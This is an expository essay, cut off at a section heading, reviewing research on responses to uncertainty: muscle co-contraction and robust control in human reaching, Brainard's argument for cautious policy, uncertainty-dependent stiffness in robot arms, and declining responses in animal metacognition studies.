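An unpredictable load pushes on the body, so a firm grip or a stiff arm directly reduces its effect. Maurus, Mahdi and Cluff (2024) removed this benefit in *Increased muscle coactivation is linked with fast feedback control* (*iScience*) by disturbing what people saw instead. Across three experiments, ninety people reached for a target with the arm in a robotic exoskeleton that hid the hand from view, while a cursor showed the hand's position. On some movements the cursor veered to the left or right of the hand's direction. Participants couldn't tell in advance which way it would go, and had 500 to 700 milliseconds to bring it to the target. Stiffening the arm couldn't straighten the cursor's path, so they had to see the error and steer against it.

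In the first experiment, 30 people experienced cursor rotations of 20 degrees in one block and 30 degrees in another. Maurus and colleagues looked for changes in the movements where nothing disturbed the cursor. Peak speed rose by an estimated 1.5 centimetres per second and came about 16 milliseconds earlier, while total movement time hardly differed. The muscles that bend and straighten the elbow were also more active, though these effects were small, at 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

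The clearest change was in how people corrected errors. At the start of randomly chosen movements, the cursor jumped 4 centimetres sideways. The jump was always the same size, so a faster sideways correction means a higher feedback gain. Between 180 and 230 milliseconds after the jump, corrections were faster when people had been experiencing the more variable rotations, with effects of 0.9 standard deviations for rightward jumps and 1.3 for leftward ones. Across the three experiments, responses to both vision and the felt position of the arm increased.

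Maurus and colleagues suggest that co-contraction prepares the nervous system to respond quickly, which agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that most of its benefit appears after reflexes have had time to act. Stiffness couldn't help with the cursor, so resisting outside forces can't be the only reason people co-contract. But co-contraction and faster corrections occurred together, and the faster corrections may have come from elsewhere in the nervous system.

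The 30-degree rotations were 50% larger than the 20-degree ones and, because they went left or right at random, their standard deviation was also 50% higher. People may therefore have been responding to the size of the errors rather than their unpredictability. Maurus, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments*, had found a similar tuning of feedback responses to physical disturbances that changed during the movement.

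*Convergent models of handedness and brain lateralization* (2014) describes a study by Takahashi and colleagues that comes closer to separating size from variability. The study compared a sideways force of constant strength with one that had the same average strength but varied between movements. People adapted to both, and the review cites the study as evidence that they both predict the average force and stiffen. However, matching the average force across conditions doesn't match the average error, because a person who has learned to cancel the average force still makes errors when the force varies.

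### Planning for the worst case

The natural explanation so far is that the nervous system estimates how variable the disturbance is and sets its caution accordingly. Hadjiosif and Smith propose such an estimate for grip, and calculating the best stiffness in Berret and colleagues' theory also requires one. However, Smith acknowledged to Burrows that nobody knew how neurons would compute such an estimate. Other mechanisms might produce similar behaviour with less information.

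*Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements* (Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff, 2019) argues that people can respond to an unpredictable disturbance without an accurate model of it. The paper draws on robust control, which chooses actions to limit the damage from the worst disturbance considered. *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control* (Ueyama, 2014) describes the principle as minimising the maximal cost, whereas most models of movement minimise the average cost.

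A one-dimensional example shows what this changes. Let $x$ be the distance from the hand to its target, $f$ the correction and $w$ the disturbance, with $dx/dt = f + w$. Imagine an opponent who picks $w$ to do as much harm as possible but has to pay for using force. The person minimises, and the opponent maximises,

$$\int_0^\infty \big(q x^2 + f^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\big)\,dt.$$

Here $q$ is the penalty on error and $\gamma$ sets the price of the disturbance. A low price means a strong opponent. The solution is to correct each error with $f = -Lx$, where the feedback gain is

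$$L = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1 - 1/\gamma^2}}$$

for any $\gamma$ above 1. When the price is extremely high, the opponent does nothing and the gain is $\sqrt{q}$, which is also what a controller that minimises average cost would use. At $\gamma = 1.25$ the gain is two thirds higher. A higher gain also makes the hand set off faster, because the controller treats the initial distance to the target as an error to remove.

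Crevecoeur (2019), in *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models*, derived these two changes from a fuller simulation of the arm, and both appeared in the experiments. After a single unpredictable disturbance, people made their next movements faster, and their rapid responses to pushes had a higher gain. The arm then strayed less whichever way it was pushed, so people hadn't merely learned to oppose the push they had just felt. They also tensed opposing muscles together (co-contraction), which strengthened a muscle's response whether a push stretched or shortened it.

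*Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation* (2023) adds evidence that people can resist a force without modelling it well. In one experiment, the nondominant arm moved faster and produced larger peak forces than the dominant arm but strayed about as far off course. The robot pushed harder on faster movements, so the nondominant arm must have been resisting more strongly. Yet its forces matched the robot's force less closely over time, as expected from strong general resistance and a poor model. In a second experiment, both arms sped up on undisturbed movements once disturbed ones began to appear at random.

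A steering study is harder to interpret. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) had 22 people steer a moving platform along virtual roads while random forces shook it. When the road widened, people kept the control strategy they had used on the narrow road, although they could have relaxed it. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people put robustness ahead of efficiency. But people also largely kept their strategy when a wide road became narrow, although a driver who put robustness first would have tightened control. Habit, or the effort of changing a strategy that works, could explain much of the persistence in both cases.

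Worst-case control does not specify what sets the strength of the imagined opponent. The formula for the gain contains the penalty $\gamma$ but no variance, so something outside the formula must lower $\gamma$ after a surprise. A variance estimate could do this, because it rises sharply when a large error follows a long calm spell. Robust control therefore mainly describes the rule that produces caution, and is compatible with several accounts of how uncertainty is estimated.

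### A running total of recent errors

The nervous system might also do without a separate estimate. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Human impedance modulation to improve visuo-haptic perception*, describe an earlier model of learning in which co-contraction grows after each error and otherwise fades. If $u$ is the level of co-contraction on one movement and $e$ the error, the level on the next movement is

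$$u_{\text{next}} = a|e| + (1-g)\,u.$$

The constant $a$ sets how strongly an error raises co-contraction, and $g$, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the old level is lost with each movement. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts, so missing to the left has the same effect as missing to the right. *Generalization in Adaptation to Stable and Unstable Dynamics* (2012) derives the learning rule by assuming that the nervous system reduces the sum of error and muscle activity. After each movement, it adjusts muscle activity slightly to lower this sum. The error term raises activity, and the muscle activity term lowers it.

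When conditions are stable, co-contraction settles where the average increase equals the average loss. Taking averages on both sides gives $\bar u = a\,\overline{|e|} + (1-g)\,\bar u$, and so

$$\bar u = \frac{a}{g}\,\overline{|e|}.$$

The level of co-contraction is proportional to the average size of the error. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so co-contraction scales with variability. Each error raises the muscle command, so the level of co-contraction is itself a record of recent errors. The person therefore doesn't need to estimate a variance or a probability and then convert that estimate into a response.

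The same rule explains the effect of a single disturbance. With illustrative values of $a = 0.05$ per centimetre and $g = 0.2$, one error of 4 centimetres adds 0.2 to co-contraction on the next movement, and about half of that is gone three movements later. A grip that followed this rule would also tighten after an unexpectedly light object, because that is an error too. The rule is also consistent with the drop in co-contraction that Berret and colleagues observed when a push was certain. People who can predict a push can cancel it, which leaves few errors to raise co-contraction.

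Practice has a similar effect. Suppose a robot starts to push the hand in a consistent way, the first error is 4 centimetres, and learning cuts the error by a tenth on each movement. With the constants above, co-contraction climbs to 0.54 after six movements, then falls to 0.22 after 20 and 0.03 after 40. If the push were random and errors stayed at 2 centimetres on average, co-contraction would level off at 0.5.

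*Increasing muscle co-contraction speeds up internal model acquisition during dynamic motor learning* (2018) reviews experiments in which co-contraction helps early on and declines as people learn to anticipate the force. It presents co-contraction as a temporary strategy that works against almost any disturbance until the person has learned the particular one they face. It also reports that stiffening the arm this way speeds up learning. One proposed reason is that a stiff arm stays near its intended path, so the person experiences the forces along that path rather than elsewhere. Caution in this case helps the person learn what they were uncertain about, a benefit that an agent doesn't get if its caution consists of avoiding the situation.

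Falling co-contraction doesn't prove that errors drive the process directly. A person who tracked variance would also relax as a force became familiar, because the outcomes would become less surprising. An experiment could separate the two accounts by rotating a cursor left or right at random, keeping the average error size the same while changing the variance. In one block, every rotation would be 25 degrees. In another, half would be 10 degrees and half 40. The average size is 25 degrees in both, but the standard deviation is 25 degrees in the first block and 29 in the second. If errors are proportional to rotations, the rule above predicts equal co-contraction in both blocks, while a response proportional to the standard deviation would be 17% higher in the mixed block.

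Rare pushes would give a larger difference. Stiffness reduces the errors that the rule adds up, so the two settle at a balance point. If the error is the unpredicted part of the push divided by the stiffness, and stiffness is proportional to $u$, the stiffness at that point is proportional to the square root of the average unpredicted push. For a push of size 1 that comes with probability $\alpha$, that average is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Stiffness is then proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, the standard deviation of the push. In the optimal plan of Berret and colleagues, stiffness rises more steeply at first, so an experiment with rare pushes would also test whether people plan from a known probability or add up their mistakes.

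Errors alone can't set the strength of the response. Burrows mentions that people hold a beer more tightly in a crowded bar than at home. Someone who tightens their grip as they walk in, before anybody has bumped into them, is using knowledge of the place rather than a record of recent spills. The error-based rule has no way to respond to such a cue.

Cheng and colleagues found a more direct failure of the error-driven rule. They had 22 people track a moving target with the wrist while connected to a robot tracking the same target. They could blur the target into a cloud of dots or add noise to the robot's pull. Tracking errors grew with both kinds of noise, so the rule predicts more co-contraction in both cases. People co-contracted more when the pull was noisy but less when the target was blurred. A model that weighs the quality of what people see and feel against effort matched the measurements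 better, but Cheng and colleagues had fitted its noise values to the same nine averages they used to compare the models.

Their result seems to conflict with that of Maurus and colleagues, whose participants co-contracted more when vision was unpredictable, but the tasks were different. With a rotated cursor, people could see exactly where the cursor was and had to correct quickly. With the cloud, they were unsure where the target was, but the robot's pull gave them a second source of information about it. The response depends on the source of an error as well as its size.

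### Caution early in a movement and tuning later

People may use several of these mechanisms within a single reach. Besides stiffening and raising feedback gains, they can adapt to a particular force while it acts. Unlike robust control, which resists whatever force occurs, this online adaptation involves working out which force is acting. *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* (2020) examined this using unpredictable forces. People's corrections became tuned to the force during the movement, and the adjustment carried over into the next part of the same movement sequence, much as the effects of ordinary learning do.

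*When anticipation is not enough* (2026) measured these responses, along with anticipation, in the same 34 people. A robot applied forces that were either consistent or varied unpredictably. To measure anticipation, the experimenters had the robot hold the hand to a straight channel on some movements, so that any sideways push against the wall showed what force the person expected. They took speed and the strength of corrections as signs of robust control. They measured online adaptation by how closely the timing of a person's force matched the timing of the robot's force within one movement.

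People became better at anticipating the forces when these were consistent. When the forces were unpredictable, people relied on both robust control and online adaptation. Signs of robust control dominated early in the movement and signs of online adaptation dominated the later corrections, and recordings of muscle activity showed the same order. We would expect this order if caution follows uncertainty from moment to moment. When the movement starts, the person doesn't know which force is coming and can only prepare for all of them. A few hundred milliseconds later, the person has felt the force, and a correction aimed at it helps more than general resistance.

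In the same experiment, people who showed stronger signs of robust control and online adaptation under unpredictable forces tended to learn better when the forces were consistent. This correlation doesn't show that practising one skill would improve the other, but it does make it less likely that the cautious response is a crude fallback for people who are poor at learning.

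## When uncertainty calls for yielding or doing less

Stiffening an arm protects it from outside forces, but it also makes the arm follow the person's plan more closely, and the plan may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why people tracking a target with the wrist tensed opposing muscles less when the target was blurry. Economists use similar reasoning to argue for weaker policies, and roboticists use it to decide when a robot arm should be less stiff. In both fields, uncertainty sometimes calls for a stronger response instead.

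### A stiff arm carries out a bad plan faithfully

In the tracking task, the robot's pull worked like a weak elastic band, so people could feel roughly where the target was as well as see it. The blurred target was a shifting cloud of dots, and the noise in the pull was a rapid vibration. Twenty-two people had both the view and the pull, and 13 others tracked with only one at a time. The analysis of the larger group used the 20 people with complete muscle recordings.

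| What people had | What became noisier | Co-contraction |
|---|---|---|
| View only | View | Fell |
| Pull only | Pull | Stayed low, with no clear change |
| View and pull | View | Fell |
| View and pull | Pull | Rose, but clearly only when the target was sharp |

Muscles draw the wrist towards the position the person is aiming for, and co-contraction strengthens that attraction. When the target is sharp, the aim is accurate, so a stiff wrist stays close to the target despite the vibration. When the target is blurry, a stiff wrist reproduces the errors in the aim and resists the robot's pull, which could have corrected them.

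Cheng and colleagues express this as a cost that depends on the level of co-contraction, $u$:

$$V(u) = \frac{\sigma_t^2(u)\,\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_t^2(u)+\sigma_h^2} + \frac{\gamma}{2}u^2.$$

The fraction is the error variance that remains after a person combines two sources of information, giving more weight to the more reliable one. $\sigma_h^2$ is the noise in the force on the hand. $\sigma_t^2(u)$ is the noise in the hand's movement relative to the target, which comes partly from blurred vision and partly from the slack in a loose wrist. Co-contraction removes only the slack. The last term is effort, weighted by $\gamma$.

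Differentiating the fraction gives the benefit of slightly more co-contraction:

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_h^2}\right)^2 \times \big(\text{reduction in } \sigma_t^2\big).$$

If the two variances are equal, the squared factor is 0.25. It rises to 0.64 if the force has four times the variance of the person's own aim. If the aim has four times the variance of the force, the factor falls to 0.04, and removing slack is hardly worth the effort. The same cost function therefore predicts more stiffness when forces are noisy and less when vision is noisy.

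It also predicts that people who can't see the target should relax, however noisy the pull is. Their visual noise is effectively infinite, so the fraction reduces to $\sigma_h^2$, which co-contraction can't change. The participants who had only the pull did stay relaxed. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the fitted noise values, but it isn't a severe one. The vibration had little effect on those participants' tracking errors, so they may not have had much to respond to.

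The response to blur wasn't proportional either. The strong blur spread the dots about two and a half times as widely as the weak blur, but most of the drop in co-contraction came with the weak blur. In the fitted model, the effective visual noise is 31 for the sharp target, 64 for the weak blur and 65 for the strong blur.

A simpler explanation for the relaxation is that people treated the cloud as a larger target. Earlier reaching experiments found that people co-contract slightly less when a larger target demands less accuracy. Cheng and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but point out that it can't explain why an earlier experiment with the same kind of cloud found the opposite result.

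### When stiffening brings better information

In *Adapting the visuo-haptic perception through muscle coactivation*, Carboni, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) had 15 people track a target while a robot, simulating an elastic band, pulled the wrist towards the target's true position. The blurrier the target was, the more people ended up co-contracting.

Co-contraction had different effects in the two studies. In the earlier study, the equipment measured muscle activity and made the band stiffer as people co-contracted, so tensing the wrist gave them a stronger pull towards the real target. In the later study, the stiffness of the band was fixed, and tensing the wrist only helped it follow the person's own aim. Cheng and colleagues reconcile the results by assuming that people choose the co-contraction that gives the best combined information for the effort. On this assumption, when the band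 was a good guide to the target, people tensed in the earlier study to strengthen its pull and relaxed in the later one to let it move the wrist.

People had to learn to co-contract more when the blur was worse. In the first block of the experiment by Carboni and colleagues, co-contraction was about the same at every level of blur. It fell with practice, but less when the blur was worse. If visual uncertainty automatically increased stiffness, this difference would have appeared from the start. By the last block, tracking was about equally accurate at all levels of blur. People could have tracked even more accurately by tensing hard throughout, but they used co-contraction only to make up for the blur.

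When two people hold the same object, each can treat the other's movements as information or as interference. In *Physically interacting humans regulate muscle coactivation to improve visuo-haptic perception*, Börner, Carboni and colleagues (2023) connected pairs of people tracking a common target. People stiffened when their partner performed worse and relaxed when their own view was blurry, which let the better-informed partner lead.

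### Brainard's argument for doing less

A central bank that raises interest rates doesn't know exactly how much the increase will lower inflation. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, the economist William Brainard (1967) worked out how this kind of uncertainty affects how large an action should be. He found that the best policy can differ markedly from what it would be if the policy's effects were known.

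In the simplest version, an agent chooses an action of size $u$ and the outcome is $bu$. The effect $b$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the agent wants the outcome to equal $y$. The average squared miss is

$$E[(bu-y)^2] = (mu-y)^2 + s^2u^2.$$

The first term is the miss the agent should expect on average. The second grows with the square of the action, because a larger action magnifies any error in the estimate of $b$. The total is smallest at

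$$u = \frac{my}{m^2+s^2}.$$

In the table, $m$ and $y$ are both 1, so an agent that was sure of its effect would choose an action of 1.

| Standard deviation of the effect | Best action | Average squared miss | Average squared miss with an action of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

At a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent accepts an average outcome of 0.8 instead of 1 because the outcome varies less. A standard deviation equal to 10% of the mean effect reduces the action by only 1%, whereas in the models of limb stiffening even a little uncertainty justified a good deal of stiffness. An agent that is uncertain about its own effect can therefore ignore small uncertainty, but should do very little when the uncertainty is large.

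Uncertainty from an outside disturbance doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the outcome is $bu + e$, where $e$ is a random disturbance with mean zero, independent of $b$. The disturbance adds the same amount to the average squared miss whatever the agent does, so the best action doesn't change. To decide whether to act less, an agent therefore needs to know both how uncertain the outcome is and how much of that uncertainty grows with its own action.

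*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the result to repeated decisions and finds that it is generally best for the agent to go part of the way towards its goal at each step instead of making the whole correction at once.

### When the same doubt calls for doing more

Brainard's formula assumes that the effect of the action is independent of everything else that moves the outcome. If $b$ and $e$ have covariance $c$, the best action becomes

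$$u = \frac{my-c}{m^2+s^2}.$$

When $c$ is negative, the action tends to work best when the disturbance is pushing the outcome down, so a strong action also helps protect against the disturbance. With $m$ and $y$ at 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action exceeds 1 once $c$ is below $-0.25$, and the agent should then do more than it would if it were certain.

Doubt about what happens if the agent does nothing can also justify a stronger response. The Banque de France cites a 2002 paper by Söderström, which shows that a central bank should act more aggressively if it doesn't know how long inflation shocks will last. A small example gives the reason. An agent faces an error of size $x$ and can remove an amount $u$ of it at a cost of $u^2$. What remains is then multiplied by an uncertain factor with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The average total cost is

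$$u^2 + (m^2+s^2)(x-u)^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$u = \frac{m^2+s^2}{1+m^2+s^2}\,x.$$

With $m=1$, the agent should remove half of the error if it knows the factor exactly, and two thirds if the standard deviation is 1. Uncertainty enters the outcome through the error the agent leaves uncorrected, whereas in Brainard's model it enters through the action. The same would be true for a driver who isn't sure how fast a drifting car is heading for the kerb, since the uncertainty comes from letting the car drift.

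Caution can defeat itself when other people react to it. In the Banque de France analysis, a central bank's cautious response to inflation leads people to expect more inflation. The central bank responds cautiously to this too, and expectations rise further. In a one-off decision, it can end up having to do as much as it would have without the caution, with inflation further from its target. If people take time to learn about the shock, the central bank can start cautiously, but it must eventually set the interest rate it would have set if it had ignored the uncertainty.

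### Robots that soften and robots that stiffen

A robot arm's stiffness is how hard its motors pull back when something displaces the arm, and it is usually set in the controller. *Model Predictive Impedance Control with Gaussian Processes for Human and Environment Interaction* (Haninger, Hegeler and Peternel, 2022) reviews how robots should adjust stiffness and distinguishes five kinds of uncertainty.

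| What is uncertain | Stiffness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The path, because human demonstrations of it varied | Lower | Precision probably doesn't matter there |
| Whether the learned skill applies in this place | Lower | The learned action may be unsafe |
| Where a surface or obstacle is | Lower | Unexpected contact would cause large forces |
| Outside forces that push the arm | Higher | The arm has to stay on course |
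| What a human partner wants | Lower | The partner can decide |

The inference that a task needs precision because its demonstrations vary little can be wrong. A wall may have guided the demonstrator's hand. A controller that stiffens wherever the demonstrations agree would then press a stiff arm against the wall.

Many controllers estimate uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions become less certain further from the training data. Arduengo, Colomé and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration*, taught a robot to open doors from six recordings of a person opening three doors of different widths. The stiffness followed

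$$k = k_{\max} - \frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-\alpha(\sigma-\beta)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, $\beta$ is the level at which stiffness is halfway between its limits, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it changes. With the values they chose, stiffness is 481 at an uncertainty of 0.005, 300 at 0.01 and 119 at 0.015. The rule is thus close to a threshold. It softened the arm late in the movement, where doors of different widths follow different arcs, so the door itself could guide the hand.

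*ILoSA*, by Franzese, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), presents a robot arm controller that both resists and yields. When something pushes the arm away from familiar positions, the controller pushes it back towards them. If the arm still reaches a place where uncertainty is near its maximum, its stiffness falls to zero and it stops. Franzese and colleagues describe the limp arm as a non-verbal request for teaching, since a person can easily move it and show it what to do.

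*Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human–Robot Collaboration* (Otake, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot policy that generates several possible movements. A robot and a person carried a light box together in one of four directions. The policy generated ten candidate movements at a time, each about three seconds long. The more these differed, the softer the robot's arm became, so the person could steer it when choosing a direction. The arm then stiffened to help with the carrying.

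This robot succeeded in 57 of 60 trials. The same program with a fixed medium stiffness succeeded in 50, and a program that produced only one candidate movement, also with fixed stiffness, succeeded in 41. Softness also limited the damage from mistakes. Near the end of some trials, the robot seemed to mistake the final position for another decision point and started to move back, but the person could hold it in place.

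The experiment doesn't show that strangers could work with the robot as easily, because one of its designers gave all the demonstrations and was the partner in every test. The adaptive version also had a wider range of stiffness than the fixed one, which may explain part of the gain. Otake and colleagues caution that disagreement among the candidates doesn't measure whether the situation is unfamiliar. In an unfamiliar scene, all ten candidates could agree on the wrong movement, and the arm would then carry it out stiffly.

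Yielding is the wrong response when a task requires overcoming resistance. A camera can't show how tightly a bottle cap is screwed on, and a robot arm that yields to the resistance won't open the bottle. Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, added a software layer beneath a learned policy for two such tasks, unscrewing a cap and pushing a metal part along a groove. If the robot moved at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, the software gradually raised the arm's stiffness, but only in the direction of the policy's intended motion.

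Success rose from 52% to 90% over 60 trials with each version. At the two highest levels of resistance, which were absent from the training data, it rose from 0 of 20 trials to 16 of 20. At the highest resistance in the pushing task, the peak sideways force was typically 18 newtons for the arm that stiffened in only one direction, compared with 48 for an arm stiff in every direction. Successful pushes took longer, typically 65 seconds instead of 45.

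In 28 of the 29 trials that failed without the extra stiffness, the software had detected that the robot was stuck, but the robot had no way to respond. The software measures a shortfall in movement rather than uncertainty, much like the rule that raises a person's co-contraction after each error. It can't tell a tight cap from an obstacle that the arm shouldn't push, such as someone's hand. So the designers have to know beforehand that force is appropriate for the task, and Cufino and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover unexpected obstacles.

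A controller can also weigh its own uncertainty against its partner's. *Interacting humans and robots can improve sensory prediction by adapting their viscoelasticity* (Cheng, Eden and colleagues, 2024) tested such a controller with 12 people who tracked a target while connected to a robot. The table shows the stiffness the controller set, in newton-metres per radian.

| | Person sees a sharp target | Person sees a blurry target |
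|---|---|---|
| Robot has accurate target data | 29.1 | 40.9 |
| Robot has faulty target data | 8.7 | 11.2 |

The robot's own uncertainty had the larger effect. When only the robot had bad information, softening the robot reduced the person's effort compared with always keeping it stiff, because the person no longer had to counteract its errors. The experimenters had set the noise, so the controller could calculate the best stiffness from known values. A robot outside the laboratory would have to estimate both its own error and its partner's.

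### What stiffening costs

Stiffening uses energy and can also make it harder to change course. De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre (2022), in *Reward-Dependent Selection of Feedback Gains Impacts Rapid Motor Decisions*, had 20 people reach for any of three targets while a robot sometimes pushed the hand sideways. After a push, a side target could be easier to reach than the middle one. People were less likely to switch to a side target when they had been moving more vigorously, with stronger corrections.

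That was only a correlation, so De Comite and colleagues then changed muscle activity directly in another 19 people. A steady leftward force made the muscles that pull the arm to the right work harder and left the opposing muscles less active. Under this force, people switched more often to the target on the right, where the less active muscles resisted the movement less. Because the force loaded only one side of the arm, the experiment is more direct evidence that people avoid muscle activity and strong corrections than that they avoid co-contraction.

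A cautious start to a reach makes some later changes less likely, but people keep some flexibility. De Comité's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Studies of Dynamical Control Policies Underlying Human Reaching Movements*, also reports that people can adjust how they control the arm during a reach if the task's demands change.

People often stiffen while standing because they fear a fall, but the benefits are uncertain. Martino, Beck and Ting (2023), in *Voluntary muscle coactivation in quiet standing elicits reciprocal rather than coactive agonist-antagonist*, asked 13 young adults either to relax or to tense their legs before a platform slid backwards under them. Tensing made no measurable difference to the body's movement in the first 75 milliseconds. The ankles then produced about 23% more corrective torque, but the body's forward movement shortly afterwards was only slightly smaller,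 3.1 centimetres instead of 3.3.

Martino and colleagues also measured the largest slide each person could withstand without taking a step. Tensing lowered this limit in six people and raised it in three, with no significant difference on average. Some people leaned forward as they tensed, and those who leaned further tended to have a lower limit. The ankle is also only one of the joints that keep a standing person upright, and people may rely more on their hips in a large slide. That could explain why stiffening helped much less here than at the elbow in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues.

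These participants tensed their muscles on instruction while watching a display of their muscle activity. Stiffening from fear is usually involuntary and may use different nerve pathways, so the experiment can't settle whether fearful stiffening helps. Studies of older people and people with movement disorders link co-contraction to poor balance, but the poor balance may cause the co-contraction, since unsteady people have more reason to stiffen. In one study of older adults, loss of balance was associated with co-contraction after the platform moved but not before, which weakens the case that bracing in advance caused it.

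Whether a stiff ankle helps also depends on the type of disturbance. When the ground slides, stiffness can help bring the leg back to its original angle. When the ground tilts, as in the simulation by Van Wouwe and colleagues, a looser ankle is better, so bracing out of fear may make a fall more likely.

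## Declining and avoiding as responses to uncertainty in animals and people

People stiffen a limb against disturbances they can't escape. When they face a choice, they can often decline it. In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published an experiment in which a bottlenose dolphin called Natua could also decline.

Natua heard a tone and touched one paddle if it was high or another if it was low. Half the tones were high, always 2,100 hertz. The low ones ranged from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz, so some were easy to tell from the high tone and others almost impossible. A wrong answer usually brought a timeout instead of food. Natua could also make a third response, which cancelled the trial and replaced it with an easy one.

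In *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) estimate that the dolphin Natua switched between "low" and "high" at about 2,080 hertz. He declined most often near 2,085 hertz, about an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. Human participants in the same experiment also declined mainly near the limit of what they could tell apart, and their pattern of responses was nearly identical to Natua's.

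Natua's swimming followed the same pattern. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, recall that on easy trials he swam at the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On hard trials he slowed down and wavered. Observers who didn't know the pitch of each tone rated this hesitation, and their ratings were highest at the pitches where he declined most often.

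### Choosing before the test

Natua had all three responses available at once, which allows a simpler explanation. An animal with no answer may choose the third option only because neither of the others attracts it. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, call this response competition and explain that experimenters can prevent it by making the animal decide before the test begins.

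In 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton showed macaques a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test on it or decline. On other trials, they had to take the test. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were right more often on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take.

Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four. It will be right on 70% of compulsory tests. If it declines tests at random, it will also score 70% on the tests it chooses to take, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will score 100%. A higher score on chosen tests than on compulsory ones therefore means that the monkey's choices contain information about its memory.

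The monkeys could have used the length of the delay to judge whether they were likely to remember the picture, since they forget more over longer delays. Hampton therefore included trials with no picture. The monkeys declined far more often on these than on ordinary trials with the same delay.

### A sense of doubt or a history of rewards

Smith and others interpret declining as a sign of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. On this view, the animal declines because it detects that it is unsure. Critics proposed that the animal only learns which stimuli have led to bad outcomes.

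Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining earns 0.2. Answering then earns an average of 0.9 at a tone where an animal is right 95% of the time, and 0.1 at a tone where it is right 55% of the time. An animal that stored the average for each tone would answer the easy tones and decline the hard ones, without any access to its own doubt. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues accept that such a mechanism can reproduce some of the published results, and that the dolphin experiment is open to the objection.

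Later experiments removed the cues that such a mechanism needs.

| Change to the experiment | What the animal can no longer use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether two patterns are equally dense, at several densities | A particular pattern that signals difficulty | Monkeys declined the close comparisons, much as people did |
| Declining brings only the next random trial | A reward for declining | Monkeys still declined the hardest trials most |
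| Feedback comes after a block of trials, in a different order | A link between a pattern and its outcome | One of two monkeys still declined selectively |
| A new kind of task, with delayed feedback | Habits specific to the old task | Monkeys still declined the hardest trials |

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues gave monkeys delayed feedback as they judged whether boxes of dots were sparse or dense on a scale of 26 densities. The true boundary lay between 13 and 14, but the monkey that succeeded had put his own boundary at about 9. When he answered, he was right 95% of the time at density 6 and only 24% of the time at density 13, yet he declined to answer at both densities equally often. A learner driven by past rewards would have declined far more often at density 13, but his declining depended on how close a box was to his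 own boundary.

This is good evidence against the reward account, though it comes from one animal. It also shows a weakness of using doubt as a guide to caution. The monkey could tell that a box was near his boundary but not that the boundary was in the wrong place, so he kept answering at a density where he was usually wrong. In this case, he would have avoided more errors by keeping track of his rewards.

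In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues moved monkeys between tasks, for example from judging the density of dots to judging the length of lines. This change is useful for studying caution because an agent that relies on reward history has to make mistakes in each new situation before it becomes careful there. The monkeys didn't need feedback on each trial to work out which trials to decline.

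Differences between species are weaker evidence. Six capuchin monkeys readily learned a rewarded "middle" response for medium densities but hardly ever declined. Experimenters then raised the timeout for an error to 90 seconds, enough time for about 30 trials, and five of the six still didn't decline. Smith and colleagues argue that capuchins would have learned to decline if reward learning were enough. But the middle response earned food directly and declining did not, so declining may have been harder to learn. Pigeons had also failed such tests by 2009, but *Animal Metacognition* (Beran, 2019) lists several later studies in which they did better.

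By 2019, according to Beran, researchers broadly agreed that reward learning alone can't explain many of the results, although the psychologist Jonathon Crystal remained sceptical. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams accept that the animals make flexible decisions but deny that this is metacognition. In their view, an animal can judge that a choice is risky without representing its own state of mind. They cite a study in which people's performance on a declining task had little or no relation to how well they could state their confidence. Autistic participants did as well as others on the declining task but were worse at stating their confidence.

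Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking, but they acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish being unsure from knowing that one is unsure. *Submetacognition* (2026), a conference abstract, returns to the older debate over associative explanations. Uncertainty can make an animal cautious even if the animal doesn't know it is unsure, so this mechanism can work whichever side is right. It can also be inaccurate. Beran describes a study in which conspicuous features of the stimuli misled monkeys about how well they were doing, as also happens to people.

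### Fear that fades as outcomes become predictable

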